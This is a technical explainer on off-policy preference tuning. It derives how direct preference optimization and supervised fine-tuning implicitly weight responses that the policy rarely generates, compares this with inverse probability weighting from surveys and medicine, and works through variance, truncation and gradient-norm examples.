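# Extreme weights from rarely generated responses in off-policy preference learning

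## What are preference tuning, off-policy data and inverse probability weights?

Preference tuning is a stage in training a large language model. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to follow instructions by imitating sample answers. Developers take pairs of responses to the same prompt, labeled to show which one a human or an automated judge preferred, and adjust the model's parameters so that it produces more responses like the preferred ones. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places this stage between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and associates it mostly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

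The responses in those pairs often come from people or other models, and the model being trained might almost never have produced them itself. A similar mismatch occurs in surveys, where some groups answer far less often than others. Statisticians' standard tool for this is the inverse probability weight, and the same arithmetic appears in preference tuning.

### The probability of a whole response

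A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these token probabilities, each one conditional on everything before it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The policy, written π, is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses.

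Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, give an example using a model of restaurant queries that predicts each word from only the previous one. For the sentence "I want English food", the probabilities of the four words are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011 and 0.5, and the probability that the sentence then ends is 0.68. The product is only 0.000031, mostly because "English" is so unlikely after "want", which shows that a single unlikely token can make a whole response rare.

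Real responses run to hundreds of tokens. If each token had probability one half, a 500-token response would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, and a little past a thousand tokens the probability would be too small for a computer's ordinary floating-point format. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. The restaurant sentence has a log-probability of about −10.4. The difference between two log-probabilities is the logarithm of their ratio, so a gap of only 10 means that one response is about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

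Every long response has a low absolute probability, including the ones a model typically produces. Here, a response counts as rarely generated if its probability under the current policy is far below its frequency in the training data.

### Preference pairs and direct preference optimization

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. To learn from such labels one needs an account of how they arise, and the common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

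P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give an even chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference in reward matters.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model to the pairs. It then trains the policy π to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the initial policy. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses.

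Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result: for any reward r, the policy that best solves the penalized problem is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But one can turn the equation around and solve for the reward:

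r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is the probability of a preference in terms of the policy alone. Fitting it to the labels by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss, an average over the pairs in the dataset:

L = −E[ log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ) ]

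The quantity r̂(y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] is the implicit reward of a response. With it, the gradient of the loss takes a compact form:

∇L = −β E[ σ(r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺)) × ( ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) ) ]

Each training step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to this gradient. The term ∇log π(y⁺ | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of the chosen response fastest, and moving along the term with the minus sign lowers the log-probability of the rejected response.

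The sigmoid coefficient gives a pair more weight the more the implicit rewards favor the rejected response. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the coefficient is one half for every pair. Suppose β is 0.1 and, during training, the log-probability of the chosen response rises by 10 while that of the rejected response falls by 10. The margin is then 2 and the coefficient is 0.12, about a quarter of its initial value. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this coefficient could make the model degenerate.

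The constant β appears twice, as an overall multiplier and inside the implicit rewards. With a large β, a small departure from the reference model produces a large difference in reward, so the coefficient shrinks early. A small β lets the policy drift further from the reference model before the coefficient shrinks.

DPO spread quickly because it needs little more than an ordinary supervised training setup. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used it or a variant. The ratio in the DPO formula compares the policy with its starting point, but the loss does not compare how often the policy would produce a response with how often the dataset contains it.

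### On-policy and off-policy data

The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" come from reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an on-policy method as one that updates the policy with data that policy has just collected. An off-policy method also uses data from other or earlier policies. In the offline setting, the dataset is complete before training begins, and the policy that collected it may be unknown. This report uses μ for the data distribution, from which the training responses came.

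*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tuned Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an instruction-tuned model with eight billion parameters, on pairs of responses from two Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. It treated the larger model's response as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected. These pairs are off-policy data because Tülu wrote neither response.

*OffSeeker* (2026) describes using on-policy data to train an agent for web research. The fine-tuned model made several attempts at each task. The developers scored the attempts, paired the two best with the two worst, and kept the roughly 21,000 pairs whose scores differed. The data are on-policy because every response came from the model the developers were about to tune.

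Strictly, even these pairs are on-policy only for the first update, because that update changes the policy that generated them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses a looser definition that includes pairs from a recent checkpoint of the model. Online DPO meets the strict definition by generating and labelling new responses throughout training. This requires a human or a reward model to be available during the run, which adds to computing and annotation costs.

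Off-policy pairs remain common partly because they cost less and can be reused. *DCRM* (2025) points out that datasets with responses from two different humans or models do not depend on the policy, so one dataset can serve many models. Off-policy pairs can also provide more contrast between chosen and rejected responses. When the developers of the open model Olmo 3 replaced the generators in their older preference data with better ones, they saw no improvement, which *Olmo 3* (2025) attributes to the responses all being too good to differ meaningfully. Pairing a strong model with a weak one restores the difference. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller.

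Rafailov and colleagues had already recognized this problem. Their derivation starts with responses from the reference model, but they expected people to reuse public datasets. When the model that generated a dataset was unavailable, they first trained the reference model on the chosen responses to bring its distribution closer to that of the unavailable model.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) tested how often a model assigns lower probability to off-policy responses than to its own. For each of 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, it compared two responses from the dataset with two generated by the model. The model's own response had the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. Off-policy responses were therefore usually less likely, but these win rates don't measure by how much, because a response that is slightly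 less likely counts the same as one that is a billion times less likely.

### Inverse probability weighting

*Introduction to Inverse Probability Weighting* (Carpenter and Kenward, 2005) gives a small example in which nine people belong to three groups and some of them do not answer a survey.

| Group | True values | Answers received | Probability of answering | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 3 |
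| B | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2/3 | 3/2 |

The true mean is 2. The mean of the six answers is 13/6, or about 2.17, which is too high because most of group A did not answer. If each answer is weighted by one over its probability of arriving, the one person in group A who answered stands in for three. The weighted total is then 3 + 6 + 9 = 18, the weights sum to 9, and the weighted mean is 2. The weights add up to the number of people in the population, which *Missing data in ecology* describes as the usual property of such weights in survey sampling.

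In medicine, this probability is the propensity, the chance that a patient received the treatment they did, given their characteristics. *An introduction to inverse probability of treatment weighting in observational research* (Chesnaye, Stel and colleagues) uses the example of kidney patients who receive either long or conventional dialysis sessions. If a patient with diabetes has a 25% chance of long sessions, each diabetic patient who got them has a weight of 1/0.25 = 4, and each one who got conventional sessions has a weight of 1/0.75 = 1.33. The weighted groups then contain the same share of diabetics, so a difference in survival can no longer be due to diabetes.

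Such corrections can change a conclusion considerably. *Inverse probability weighting* (Mansournia and Altman, 2016) describes a study of warfarin after stroke in which the unadjusted hazard ratio for cardiac events was 0.73 in favour of the drug. Weighting moved the ratio to 0.87, which cut the apparent benefit by about half.

Propensities close to zero cause problems because they produce very large weights. A patient who had a 1% chance of receiving the treatment they got has a weight of 100, and a few such patients can determine the result. Statisticians respond by dropping these patients (trimming), capping their weights (truncation) or rescaling all weights so that they vary less (stabilization).

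### From surveys to importance sampling

Importance sampling generalizes the idea. Suppose one wants the average of some quantity f(y) over responses from π, but has only responses from μ. Multiplying and dividing by μ(y) gives

E_π[f(y)] = Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ μ(y) × [π(y)/μ(y)] × f(y) = E_μ[ (π(y)/μ(y)) f(y) ]

So one can average over the data, weighting each response by the exact correction weight π/μ (omitting the prompt x for brevity). Suppose short answers make up 10% of the data and 50% of what the policy produces. Each short answer in the data then has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each longer one a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, so the weighted share of short answers is 50%, the same as under the policy. In the survey, the target gives every person the same probability, so the numerator is constant and the weight is proportional to the inverse of the person's probability of being sampled.

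The weight can also be very small. A response that makes up 10% of the data but only 0.1% of the policy's output has a correction weight of 0.01.

Owen (2018) shows in *Monte Carlo* that the identity holds only if μ gives positive probability to every response for which π(y)f(y) is not zero. This condition is called overlap, or coverage, and it is needed because weighting cannot recover responses that never appear in the data.

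### Bias, variance and effective sample size

An estimate can go wrong in two ways. Its bias is the difference between the truth and the average of the estimate over many repeated samples. Its variance is the average squared distance between single estimates and that average. The mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, combines them:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

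An estimator with no bias and a standard deviation of 3 has a mean squared error of 9. One with a bias of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has a mean squared error of 2 and is usually the better choice. Importance sampling with exact weights has no bias when overlap holds, but its variance can be very large or even, Owen warns, infinite.

A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would give about the same precision:

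nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size lies between 1, when one observation has all the weight, and n, when all weights are equal. For the six survey answers it is 9²/16.5, or about 4.9, a small loss. Owen gives a much worse case, estimating the probability that a software project of ten tasks would take more than 70 days. This is a very rare event, so he made it common by simulating tasks that took four times as long on average, then weighted the samples to correct for the change. He drew 10,000 samples, but the effective sample size was again about 4.9, and a single draw carried 43% of the total weight. The formula is a rule of thumb, since it treats the weights as fixed when they depend on the same random draws as f, but a drop from 10,000 to about 4.9 is clearly a severe loss.

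DPO applies no correction weight to off-policy pairs. Each response therefore counts μ/π times as much as it would under on-policy sampling, and this factor grows as the policy becomes less likely to produce the response. Do a few rare responses then dominate training, as one draw dominated Owen's simulation? When they do, is it better to sample from the current model or to apply truncated importance weights, given the bias, variance and cost of each?

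## In what sense does off-policy tuning inverse-weight rare responses?

The inverse weight appears when one rewrites the training gradient, which is an average over the data, as an average over the policy's own responses. The DPO loss itself does not divide by the probability that the current policy would generate a response. The derivation is simplest for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the imitation stage that usually comes before preference tuning, because SFT involves only one response at a time.

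### Deriving the weight for supervised fine-tuning

SFT minimizes −log π(y), averaged over the responses in the dataset. Each step therefore moves the parameters in the direction

E_μ[∇log π(y)] = Σ μ(y) ∇log π(y)

Multiplying and dividing by π(y) is the same move as in importance sampling, with the two distributions swapped:

Σ μ(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ π(y) × [μ(y)/π(y)] × ∇log π(y) = E_π[ (μ(y)/π(y)) ∇log π(y) ]

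Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, did this for datasets with a single reference answer y* per prompt. There μ is 1 for the reference answer and 0 for everything else, so the reference answer has a weight of 1/π(y*), which is 1,000 if the policy gives that answer once in a thousand attempts. They compared the result with the basic update of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient E_π[r(y) ∇log π(y)], where r is the reward. SFT can then be read as reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples, with an extra factor of 1/π multiplying a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise.

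Wu and colleagues blame this 1/π factor for SFT's tendency to generalize worse than reinforcement learning. Their fix, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the policy's current probability of that token, which cancels the factor.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same gradient as giving every demonstration a fixed coefficient of 1. Both descriptions are correct, since the coefficient is 1 in an average over the data and μ/π in an average over the policy's samples. But they lead to opposite objections. Wu and colleagues object that unlikely answers count too much, while *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* objects that answers the model has already mastered count as much as those it cannot yet produce. One can't settle this disagreement with algebra, because the coefficient depends on which distribution one averages over.

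### Extending it to preference pairs

Suppose that someone draws two responses independently from μ and a judge then picks the better one. The probability of getting a pair with y⁺ chosen and y⁻ rejected is

2 × μ(y⁺) × μ(y⁻) × P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻)

The factor of 2 is there because the responses could have come in either order. If the policy had generated the responses and the same judge had labeled them, the expression would have π in place of μ. Dividing one by the other gives the pair's weight relative to on-policy DPO:

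[μ(y⁺) μ(y⁻)] / [π(y⁺) π(y⁻)]

The judge's probability cancels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) derives the exact correction weight for a pair, which is the reciprocal of this expression, and uses it to retrain reward models as the policy changes.

The pair weight is separate from the sigmoid coefficient in the DPO gradient, which compares the policy with the reference model and ignores where the data came from. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that offline DPO requires no importance ratio because its data distribution is fixed. The algorithm can indeed evaluate its loss on any set of pairs, but the pair weight measures how the resulting gradient differs from the one the policy's own responses would have produced.

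The cancellation fails for datasets that label a strong model's response as chosen and a weak model's as rejected without asking a judge. The weight is then

[μ_strong(y⁺) μ_weak(y⁻)] / [2 π(y⁺) π(y⁻) P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻)]

The judge's probability stays in the denominator, so pairs that a judge would probably have labeled the other way get more weight than they would under the product formula.

### An example with three responses

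Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The policy nearly always gives A, while half of the data consists of C.

| Response | Policy π | Data μ | Implicit weight μ/π | Exact correction weight π/μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.02 |

C has an implicit weight of 50 because it appears 50 times as often in the data as it would in data generated by the policy.

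A pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. Pairs of B and C make up 30% of the pairs drawn from the data but only 0.18% of those the policy would generate, so they have a weight of about 167. A pair of A and C has a weight of 11, because A's low weight partly offsets C's high weight. A pair of A and B has a weight of 0.74. The largest weights thus belong to pairs in which the policy would rarely generate either response, as is usually the case when both come from other models.

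### The two weights are extreme in opposite places

The implicit weight and the correction weight are reciprocals. If the policy's probability of C fell to 0.0001, the implicit weight of C would rise to 5,000 and its correction weight would fall to 0.0002. The correction weight is large when the policy favors a response that the data rarely contain. If A made up only 0.1% of the data, its correction weight would be 900 and its implicit weight about 0.001.

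The choice of denominator matters when borrowing results from statistics. In preference tuning, μ corresponds to the propensity because it governs which responses enter the data. The classical inverse weight therefore has μ in the denominator and is extreme for responses that seldom enter the data. The implicit weight instead has π, the target distribution, in the denominator.

In the survey of nine people, each group is a third of the population, but the groups supplied 1, 3 and 2 of the six answers. In the unweighted mean, the groups count 0.5, 1.5 and 1 times as much as they should. These are the implicit weights, and their reciprocals, 2, 0.67 and 1, are proportional to the inverse probability weights of 3, 1 and 3/2. A response like C resembles a group that is 1% of the population but returned half of the questionnaires. A statistician could easily correct for that group by giving each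 of its answers a weight of 0.02, but would have trouble with a group that is 90% of the population and hardly ever answers.

So the extreme weights that trimming and truncation rules were designed for arise only when a method corrects for the off-policy mismatch. Ordinary off-policy training does not give such weights to rarely generated responses.

### What different corrections do to each response

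If a method multiplies each training example by a correction weight, the effective weight is that correction weight times μ/π. The table applies five choices of correction weight to the same three responses. The last column matters most because a factor shared by all responses only changes the step size.

| Correction weight | Effective weight | A | B | C | C relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
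| 1 (plain SFT or DPO) | μ/π | 0.22 | 3.3 | 50 | 225 |
| π/μ (exact) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| π/μ, truncated at 2 | min(1, 2μ/π) | 0.44 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| (π/μ)^η with η = ½ (flattened) | (μ/π)^(1−η) | 0.47 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 15 |
| π alone | μ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Truncation changes only the weight of A, the response that the policy favors and the data underrepresent. C has a correction weight of 0.02, far below any sensible cap, so truncation leaves it fully corrected. Multiplying by π/μ removes the excess influence of rare responses. The cap limits the variance that this multiplication creates when π/μ is large, but it makes responses like A count too little. A minimum correction weight of 0.1, by contrast, would again make C count five times as much as under on-policy sampling.

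Flattening changes both the large and the small weights. Ackermann and colleagues describe it as a way to accept some bias in exchange for less variance. There is no correction when η is 0, and the correction is exact when η is 1. When η is one half, C still counts 15 times as much as A. They also mention a weight that divides π by a mixture of μ and π. With equal parts of each, the correction weight is π/(½μ + ½π) and the effective weight is μ/(½μ + ½π). Neither can exceed 2, however different μ and π are. In the example, the effective weights are 0.36, 1.5 and 2.0.

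Weighting by π alone requires no knowledge of μ, which is convenient for public datasets of mixed origin. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, justify it with a thought experiment in which one draws pairs of responses from the current policy and keeps only those labelled in the dataset. Each remaining pair (y⁺, y⁻) then occurs with a frequency proportional to π(y⁺)π(y⁻), so weighting the existing pairs by this product gives the same result. Ackermann and colleagues reply that this weighting properly corrects for off-policy data only if μ is uniform. Otherwise the effective weight is μ, as in the last row.

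Both arguments are correct, but they average over different things. For one fixed dataset without repeated pairs, weighting by π gives the on-policy loss over the pairs in that dataset, up to a constant. But which pairs are in the dataset depends on μ. If half of the data comes from a model with a distinctive style, the dataset will contain many different responses in that style and few in the policy's own, and weighting by π does not correct this imbalance. Each response's contribution to the loss therefore still has a factor of μ when averaged over all the datasets one might have collected.

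The same reasoning applies to dynamic fine-tuning. Weighting whole responses by π makes the average update Σ μ(y) ∇π(y), because π∇log π equals ∇π. This is the policy gradient for a reward equal to μ(y), and the policy that maximizes it always gives the most common response in the data, which is C in the example. Plain SFT would instead end up giving all three responses at their frequencies in the data. Wu and colleagues weight single tokens, and the same tendency holds for each next-token choice.

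### Does the inverse weight cause unbounded variance?

Several papers make a stronger claim about the factor 1/π. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) states that it causes unbounded variance as the probability of the reference answer approaches zero. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) attributes "gradient explosion" to the factor and cancels it for tokens whose probability falls below a threshold.

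The variance in question belongs to a procedure that nobody runs. It would draw responses from the policy, multiply each one by μ/π and average the results. As *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) notes, the variance of importance weights corresponds to a chi-square divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For the three responses it is

Var_π(μ/π) = Σ μ(y)²/π(y) − 1 = 0.04 + 1 + 25 − 1 ≈ 25

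Almost all of the variance comes from C, and it grows without limit as π(C) approaches zero. On average, 100 draws from the policy would include one C, with a weight of 50. About 37% of the time, they would include no C, and the estimate would miss half of the data distribution.

Actual training draws its examples from the dataset, where C appears half the time, each time with a coefficient of 1. To compare the two procedures, suppose the policy has one adjustable score, or logit, per response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, as a language model does for its next token. The derivative of log π(y) with respect to the score of C is 1 − π(C) = 0.99 if y is C, and −π(C) = −0.01 otherwise.

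| | Draws from the data | Hypothetical draws from the policy, weighted by μ/π |
|---|---|---|
| Value when the draw is C | 0.99 | 49.5 |
| How often that happens | 50% | 1% |
| Average over all draws | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Standard deviation if π(C) were one in a million | 0.5 | about 500 |

The two procedures have the same average, but only the second has unbounded variance. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general form: the sampling probability cancels the factor 1/π in expectation, and the factor does not make the gradient with respect to the logits unbounded.

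Wu and colleagues give a second derivation that doesn't involve sampling. Since ∇log π = ∇π/π, the SFT gradient is ∇π multiplied by 1/π, and they conclude that SFT amplifies updates for unlikely answers. But ∇π shrinks along with π. In the softmax example, the derivative of π(C) with respect to its own score is π(C)(1 − π(C)) = 0.0099, and dividing it by π(C) = 0.01 gives 0.99 again. Unlikely tokens do produce larger gradients than likely ones, but the gradients with respect to the logits are bounded, even though 1/π grows without limit as π approaches zero.

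If a method does weight examples from μ by π/μ, the weights have variance Σ π²/μ − 1. Here that is about 3.1, and nearly all of it comes from A. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains a model to give, on its first attempt, the kind of answer it gives after feedback. It drops the importance weight, on the grounds that a mild bias does less damage than the variance of the weights.

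### When does the bias matter?

The inverse-weight claim therefore holds only in the sense that the off-policy gradient is biased, meaning that on average it differs from the on-policy gradient. Whether this is a fault depends on what the training is for.

In SFT, the inverse weight is the learning signal. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) shows this for the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, a loss that fits a policy to a target distribution. The gradient of this loss is a policy gradient in which each response has an advantage of (target/policy) − 1. With μ as the target, the advantages of A, B and C are −0.78, 2.3 and 49. Training makes A less likely and B and C more likely until the policy matches the data and all three advantages are zero.

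Subtracting the 1 does not change the average update, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) uses this identity to show that one common gradient estimate also averages to zero. If one applied the exact correction weight to SFT, the average update would be E_π[∇log π(y)] = 0, and the model would learn nothing. To imitate data that the policy would rarely generate, one has to give rare responses more influence than on-policy sampling would.

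DPO is different because its labels contain information beyond the frequency of each response. For two responses y₁ and y₂, let p be the probability that the judge prefers y₁, and let m be the policy's implicit reward for y₁ minus that for y₂. Averaged over the judge's possible answers, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to m is σ(m) − p, which is zero when the policy's predicted preference probability σ(m) equals p. If the policy can match p for every pair at once, it still minimizes the loss under any positive weights on the pairs, including the implicit weights of off-policy data.

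Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove a related result for reinforcement learning. An off-policy update is consistent if its average is zero at the optimal policy, and they show that only two kinds of update in the broad class they study meet this condition. The first uses importance weights for the whole response, which recover the on-policy gradient on average. The second includes a Kullback–Leibler penalty and subtracts the right baseline. By the equation behind DPO, r(x, y) − β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] equals β log Z(x) for every response at the optimum. Subtracting that value as the baseline makes every advantage zero, regardless of how often each response appears in the data. At other policies, this second kind of update does not match the on-policy gradient.

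These results assume conditions that real tuning rarely meets. The model may be unable to match the judge on every pair, the dataset may have only one label per pair, and training usually stops after one or a few passes. The weights then determine which pairs the model fits well and which it fits poorly. Ackermann and colleagues make this argument about reward models. If no parameter setting reproduces human preferences exactly, the best fit on the initial policy's responses is generally not the best fit on a later policy's responses, and collecting more data from the initial policy does not remove the difference. Cao and colleagues' guarantee for finite datasets likewise requires the data to cover every candidate policy. They can relax this requirement to cover only the policy one wants to match, but only by shifting the baseline to make the learner more cautious.

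### Cho's loss over the current model's samples

The machine learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho, in the blog post *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, argues that on-policy sampling belongs in the definition of the loss. The usual DPO loss compares responses in a fixed dataset with each other. Nothing in it ensures that the trained model will prefer a chosen response from the dataset to some arbitrary response outside it, although users only ever see what the trained model generates. Cho therefore proposes to average the DPO loss of a pair, ℓ(y, y′), over pairs from the current model:

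J = E_{y, y′ ~ π}[ ℓ(y, y′) ]

The parameters now affect J twice, through the loss on each pair and through the choice of pairs. The gradient has a term for each:

∇J = E_{y, y′ ~ π}[ ∇ℓ(y, y′) + ℓ(y, y′) × ∇( log π(y) + log π(y′) ) ]

(The signs here follow from ℓ = −log σ. The formulas in the post mix two sign conventions.) The first term is the ordinary DPO gradient on fresh samples, which is the baseline for the pair weight derived above. The second term is new. Because ∇log π averages to zero under π, subtracting the average loss from ℓ doesn't change the expected gradient. Gradient descent therefore makes pairs less likely if their loss is above average and more likely if it is below average. Cho considers this term extremely important because it makes the trained model more likely to generate the responses on which its DPO loss is low.

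A low loss, however, means that a pair is easy to rank, and the second term raises the probability of both responses, including the rejected one. Suppose the policy produces only a good response and a bad one. A mixed pair, which the model ranks correctly, has a loss of 0.1, and a pair of identical responses has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. If the policy gives the good response 90% of the time, only 18% of pairs are mixed and the average loss is 0.59. At 50%, half of the pairs are mixed and the average loss is 0.40. If the model's ranking is held fixed, the second term would therefore push the policy toward giving the bad response more often. The first term has the opposite effect, and the post reports no experiments and doesn't settle which effect would be stronger.

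For fixed datasets, Cho multiplies the whole gradient by π(y)π(y′) / [π_ref(y)π_ref(y′)]. This is the exact correction for a pair only if the reference model generated the data, as Cho assumes. With responses from other models, it fails at the first update because the policy still equals the reference model. Every weight is then 1, and A, B and C keep their implicit weights of 0.22, 3.3 and 50. Even with the right denominator, Cho expects the variance of the estimate to become very large as the policy moves away from the model that produced the data. Cho therefore recommends drawing new pairs from the current model as often as resources allow and using importance weights in between, but notes that preference labels for new pairs are often very expensive.

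## When do rare responses dominate the gradient?

The influence of a response on training depends on how often it appears in the data and on how large a gradient each appearance produces. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, separate the two in a formula for one step of gradient descent on the DPO loss. To a first approximation, the change in a response's implicit reward is proportional to

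(frequency in the data) × (true win rate − win rate the model predicts) × (squared gradient of the implicit reward)

Because the gap between the win rates lies between −1 and 1, only the last factor, the gradient, could give a rarely generated response an extreme effect per appearance.

### The gradient of a single token

The softmax derivatives used earlier for whole responses also apply to the next token, with one logit per token in the vocabulary. If p is the vector of token probabilities and the training example has token c at this position, the gradient of log p_c with respect to the logits is e_c − p. Here e_c is the one-hot vector, which has a 1 for token c and zeros elsewhere. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, gives its length, or norm:

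‖e_c − p‖ = √(1 − 2p_c + Σ p_j²)

The sum of squared probabilities is at most 1, so the norm never exceeds √2, or about 1.41. It comes close to that limit when c is very unlikely and the policy is almost certain of some other token. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, show that for a large vocabulary the norm lies between about 1 − p_c and √2 × (1 − p_c), where p_c is the probability of c.

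| Probability of the token | 1/p | Smallest norm | Largest norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

Between the last two rows, 1/p grows by a factor of 10,000, but the bounds on the gradient grow by only 1%. By contrast, a token with probability 0.01 has a gradient 70 to 140 times as large as one with probability 0.99, mainly because the policy can learn almost nothing more from a token it already predicts with near certainty.

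The earlier example with three responses shows how frequency and gradient strength combine in supervised fine-tuning. Each response has one logit. A response's share is its gradient norm multiplied by how often it is drawn, divided by the sum of these products over all three responses. The shares ignore the directions of the gradients.

| Response | Policy π | Norm per example | Share with draws from the data | Share with draws from the policy |
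|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.13 | 2% | 49% |
| B | 0.09 | 1.28 | 36% | 46% |
| C | 0.01 | 1.34 | 62% | 5% |

C dominates here because it makes up half of the data and the policy has already learned A. If π(C) fell to one in a million and π(A) rose by the same amount, C's implicit weight would rise from 50 to 500,000, but its share of the gradient would stay at 62%.

Off-policy data also increase the average size of the gradient. When a model trains on its own samples, the gradient's expected squared norm is 1 − Σ p_j², which is close to 1 for a very uncertain policy and close to 0 for a confident one. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) relates this quantity to entropy. In the example, the expected squared norm is 0.18 for the policy's own samples and 1.39 for draws from the data.

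### Whole responses in DPO

In DPO, the dependence on probability can disappear altogether. Suppose again that the policy is a single softmax over whole responses, with a logit s(y) for each. Then log π(y) equals s(y) minus a normalizer that is the same for every response. The DPO loss contains only the difference log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻), in which the normalizers cancel and s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) remains. A step of gradient descent therefore moves the logits in the direction

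β × σ(r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺)) × (e⁺ − e⁻)

where e⁺ and e⁻ are the one-hot vectors of the chosen and the rejected response. If β is 0.1, the first step adds 0.05 to the chosen logit and subtracts 0.05 from the rejected one (with a step size of 1). This is true for every pair, whether the policy gives its responses half of the time or once in a billion attempts.

The sigmoid coefficient depends on the policy's probabilities relative to the reference model's, so a response that was rare from the start gets no larger a coefficient than a common one. The coefficient never exceeds 1.

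Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the same result for networks in which the logits of different responses have gradients that are similar in size and nearly orthogonal, so an update to one logit barely affects the others. Under these assumptions, the change in a response's logit does not depend on its probability. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives a bound that allows for shared parameters. In its model, where a response's score is a weighted sum of features, the norm of the whole DPO gradient is at most β times the average distance between the features of the chosen and rejected responses, again with no factor of 1/π.

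### Token sequences and shared parameters

A real language model has a separate softmax at every position, conditioned on the text so far. Over the tokens the chosen and rejected responses share at the start, their gradients cancel. At the first position where the responses differ, the context is still the same, so the normalizers cancel and e⁺ − e⁻ remains. After that, the contexts differ and nothing cancels exactly. Each later token in the chosen response contributes e_c − p, evaluated at its own token and context. Each later token in the rejected response contributes the negative of the same expression, also evaluated at its own token and context. The pair's coefficient multiplies both contributions.

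From this point on, token probabilities matter, but only within the limits of the first table. If two responses have 500 tokens each, and every token has a probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second, the second response is about 10¹²⁷ times less likely. Yet its token gradients are only about five times as large, because 1 − p is 0.5 instead of 0.1.

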